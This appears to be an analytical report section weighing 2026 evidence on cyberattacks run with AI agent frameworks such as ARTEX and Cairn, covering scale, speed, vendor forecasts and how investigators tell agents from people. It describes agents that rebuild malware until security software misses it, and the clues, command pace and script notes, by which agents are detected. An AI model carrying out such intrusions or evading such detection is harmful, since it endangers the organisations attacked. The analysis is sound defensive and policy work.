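In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that what separates low-risk from high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". Later cases partly support this. They clearly show that orchestration lets attackers pursue more targets, but so many attackers now use it that it does little to identify the most dangerous ones.

The clearest case of scale is VAPOR PANDA, CrowdStrike's name for a group with links to China. Trent reports that in October the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. That is an average of at least 18 organisations a day, while GTG-1002 tried about 30 in its whole campaign. A person directed the agents, which shared their findings and tried another route when blocked. The 200 organisations were targets, and the group may have broken into far fewer.

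Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes another set of attacks, carried out in August and September with a framework called Cairn. The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got access or data at 10 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). That is a little over half of the known targets, compared with a third for the hacktivist and at most 13% for GTG-1002.

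These figures do not show that AI agents became four times as successful in a year. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a target, so there may have been more than 19 targets, which would lower the share. The three sets of attackers also chose different kinds of organisation, and the investigators may have defined "target" differently.

Scaffolding is now easy to get. The developer of ARTEX withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to spread. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers have since found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, or control panels, exposed on the internet, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. The presence of a console doesn't show that an attack took place, and some presumably belong to security testers or hobbyists. The researchers also counted internet addresses,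 so a console that changed its address could appear twice. Even so, an investigator who treated every owner of such software as a top priority would have thousands of suspects.

Anthropic has changed its position, writing in September that intent, rather than sophistication, was now the main difference between state-sponsored attackers and smaller criminal groups. Several of the cases in which people directed every step were among the most serious, which would be unexpected if orchestration distinguished the more dangerous cases from the less dangerous ones.

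Most of these attacks are best described as partly autonomous, as GTG-1002's was. Unit 42 uses the word "autonomous" in the title of its Cairn report, but EconoTimes writes that human operators ran the 25 operations. Google chose an even stronger title in November, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). In Anthropic's cases, people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Some parts ran with nobody involved, such as scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

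### Familiar methods, carried out faster

The evidence agrees most closely on the attackers' methods. Verizon had found that people mostly wanted Claude's help with techniques that many known programs already used. Anthropic said in September that the attacks were familiar and relied on things like stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, the report on Unit 42's campaigns, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that the agents used standard tools.

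The NCSC came to the same conclusion on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). None of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new, and the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But attacks had become faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

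Some of Anthropic's cases are exceptions. The hacktivist found a previously undocumented flaw in website software, developed an exploit for it with Claude's help and used it on at least four victims. One of GTG-10007's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. These cases don't contradict the general finding, because exploiting a software flaw is an old technique even when the flaw is new. But the difference matters to a victim, because the furniture maker can install a repair for a known flaw but not for one the software's maker doesn't know about.

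The methods may become less familiar. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by AISI, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The test shows what the strongest models can do in a practice network, but it is not evidence that attackers have done the same.

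The later cases also supply information about speed, which the June study could not measure.

| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| Some intrusions with ARTEX, from first targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| A ShinyHunters affiliate, from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| A mass theft of login details that Mandiant investigated | Under 6 hours |

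The first figure comes from the FBI and the second from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker in the third case broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then put together a set of agents that collected thousands of login details and fixed technical problems without an operator.

Investigators tend to publish the fastest cases, so these times are not typical. AI may also not be the only reason the attacks were fast. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers Mandiant's investigations in 2025, reports that criminal groups were already concentrating on immediate impact. A fair comparison would need similar break-ins from the same months by people who did not use AI agents.

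Speed matters to defenders even if the methods are old. Zorz (2026) points out in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that people cannot respond in time if an attacker goes from a first foothold to stealing data within minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told defenders that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to switch off an important system can take an hour. He also argues that obscurity no longer protects small organisations, because skilled attackers used to be scarce and studied only valuable targets closely, while an agent can comb through even a furniture maker's forgotten web pages.

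The American agency CISA issued guidance with other national agencies at the end of November. CISA advises organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, repair known flaws promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, limit each user's rights and divide networks into separate parts. Security specialists could have given the same advice ten years ago. CISA also recommends better detection of sudden bursts of activity, which is more specific to automated attacks.

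Such bursts make today's agents fairly easy to notice, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. If investigators recognise AI agents mainly by their noise, they will miss quiet ones and overestimate how noisy agents are.

### What investigators counted and what they forecast

The cases above are concrete, but their number is small, and the firms' broader statements go well beyond them.

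| Who | Cases observed | Broader judgement or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | One break-in, 25 operations with Cairn and more than 10 other campaigns | AI has shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers |
| CrowdStrike | Four attackers, and one group with more than 200 targets | Low-skilled attackers will probably become much more dangerous within a year |
| Google and Mandiant | The mass theft of login details, and later intrusions with agentic frameworks | The era of autonomous attacks has arrived |
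| NCSC | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September | Britain may face an unprecedented rise in incidents |

Unit 42 gave its judgement at a media briefing that CyberScoop covered in August, before Unit 42 had published any of the cases in the table. Google's language became stronger within about ten weeks. In early September, Google saw the more advanced attackers beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described attackers who had used agent frameworks in highly automated intrusions, and on 16 November its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said the activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Attackers may really have changed that quickly, since ARTEX spread rapidly in the same period.

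But Google published its statement about the new era alongside a promotion for its own AI defence product, and Unit 42 lists its parent company's products beside its findings. A company that sells protection against fast, automated attacks has an interest in emphasising how fast and automated they are. That interest is a stronger reason to discount the forecasts than to discount the cases, because victims, rivals and the police could contradict details of the cases.

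In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, makes the assumption in the title and adds that their operations have benefited. He may be right, but this is not a finding. Nobody has checked all attackers, and one who used a chatbot to translate an email would count as using AI.

Government agencies, which have no product to sell, also report an increase. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks in federal agencies, state and local government, and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's "marked rise" is the most direct statement about a trend, but Martin's article on it doesn't include the number of incidents.

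Three weeks earlier, however, when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers were using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, because AI-assisted attacks could then rise while the total stayed much the same. The evidence may also have changed during November, or organisations may have become better at recognising frameworks once they knew what to look for.

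The reports are also less independent of each other than they appear. The security company Wiz, for example, saw "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents in November, but in McCarthy and Ramati (2026), *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, the company calls Google's threat analysts its internal partners. The FBI took much of its alert on ARTEX from other organisations' reports, as its references show. CISA's statement is stronger evidence on this point because the agency had dealt with incidents itself.

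### Requests on one side, traces on the other

An AI company and an investigator see different parts of the same attack. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used agents to check whether security software recognised its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic could see the agents doing this, but an investigator at one of the victims might have found only the latest version, with no way of knowing that a model had rewritten it.

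Investigators also see attacks that involve other companies' models. This matters more now than it did during the June study, because the FBI says Chinese models, led by DeepSeek's, are the most common in the attackers' ARTEX systems that analysts have examined. ARTEX can also work with Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of most ARTEX activity.

Investigators' main difficulty is showing that AI was involved at all. Unit 42 relied on clues such as the pace of the commands and the text left in scripts. According to Faisal, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control, while the agent that ran about 800 commands in 140 minutes averaged at least one every 10.5 seconds. The faster pace suggests an agent, but, as with GTG-1002, speed alone cannot rule out an ordinary script. The 8,000 commands in the full 12-day campaign average only about one every two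 minutes, so an agent that spread its work evenly could pass for a person.

The scripts also contained section headings and notes explaining the reasoning, which are common in text written by a model. These are good evidence that a model wrote the scripts but weaker evidence that an agent ran them, since a person could have copied them from a chat window. Fast commands, explanatory notes and quick adjustments after each failure make a much stronger case together than any one of them does alone.

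The best evidence comes from attacks that somebody has seen from both the attacker's side and the victim's. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described in July the part of the Russian campaign in which the group used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of what happened to the victims, though not necessarily its account of what Claude did. McCarthy and Ramati had a rarer opportunity to compare one attacker's leaked logs with the traces left at the victim. Google can also combine both kinds of evidence, since its September report drew on Mandiant's investigations and on activity detected by its own platforms, according to CyberInsider.

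Even if the two sides matched perfectly, they would cover only attacks in which somebody had already found AI. To learn how common AI-enabled attacks are, an investigator would have to check every break-in for the same signs, including the many that look ordinary, and publish the share that had them. Mandiant's annual review would be a natural place for this figure, as the 2026 edition draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. A rise in the share from one year to the next, measured under the same rules, would be much better evidence of a trend than a longer list of striking cases.
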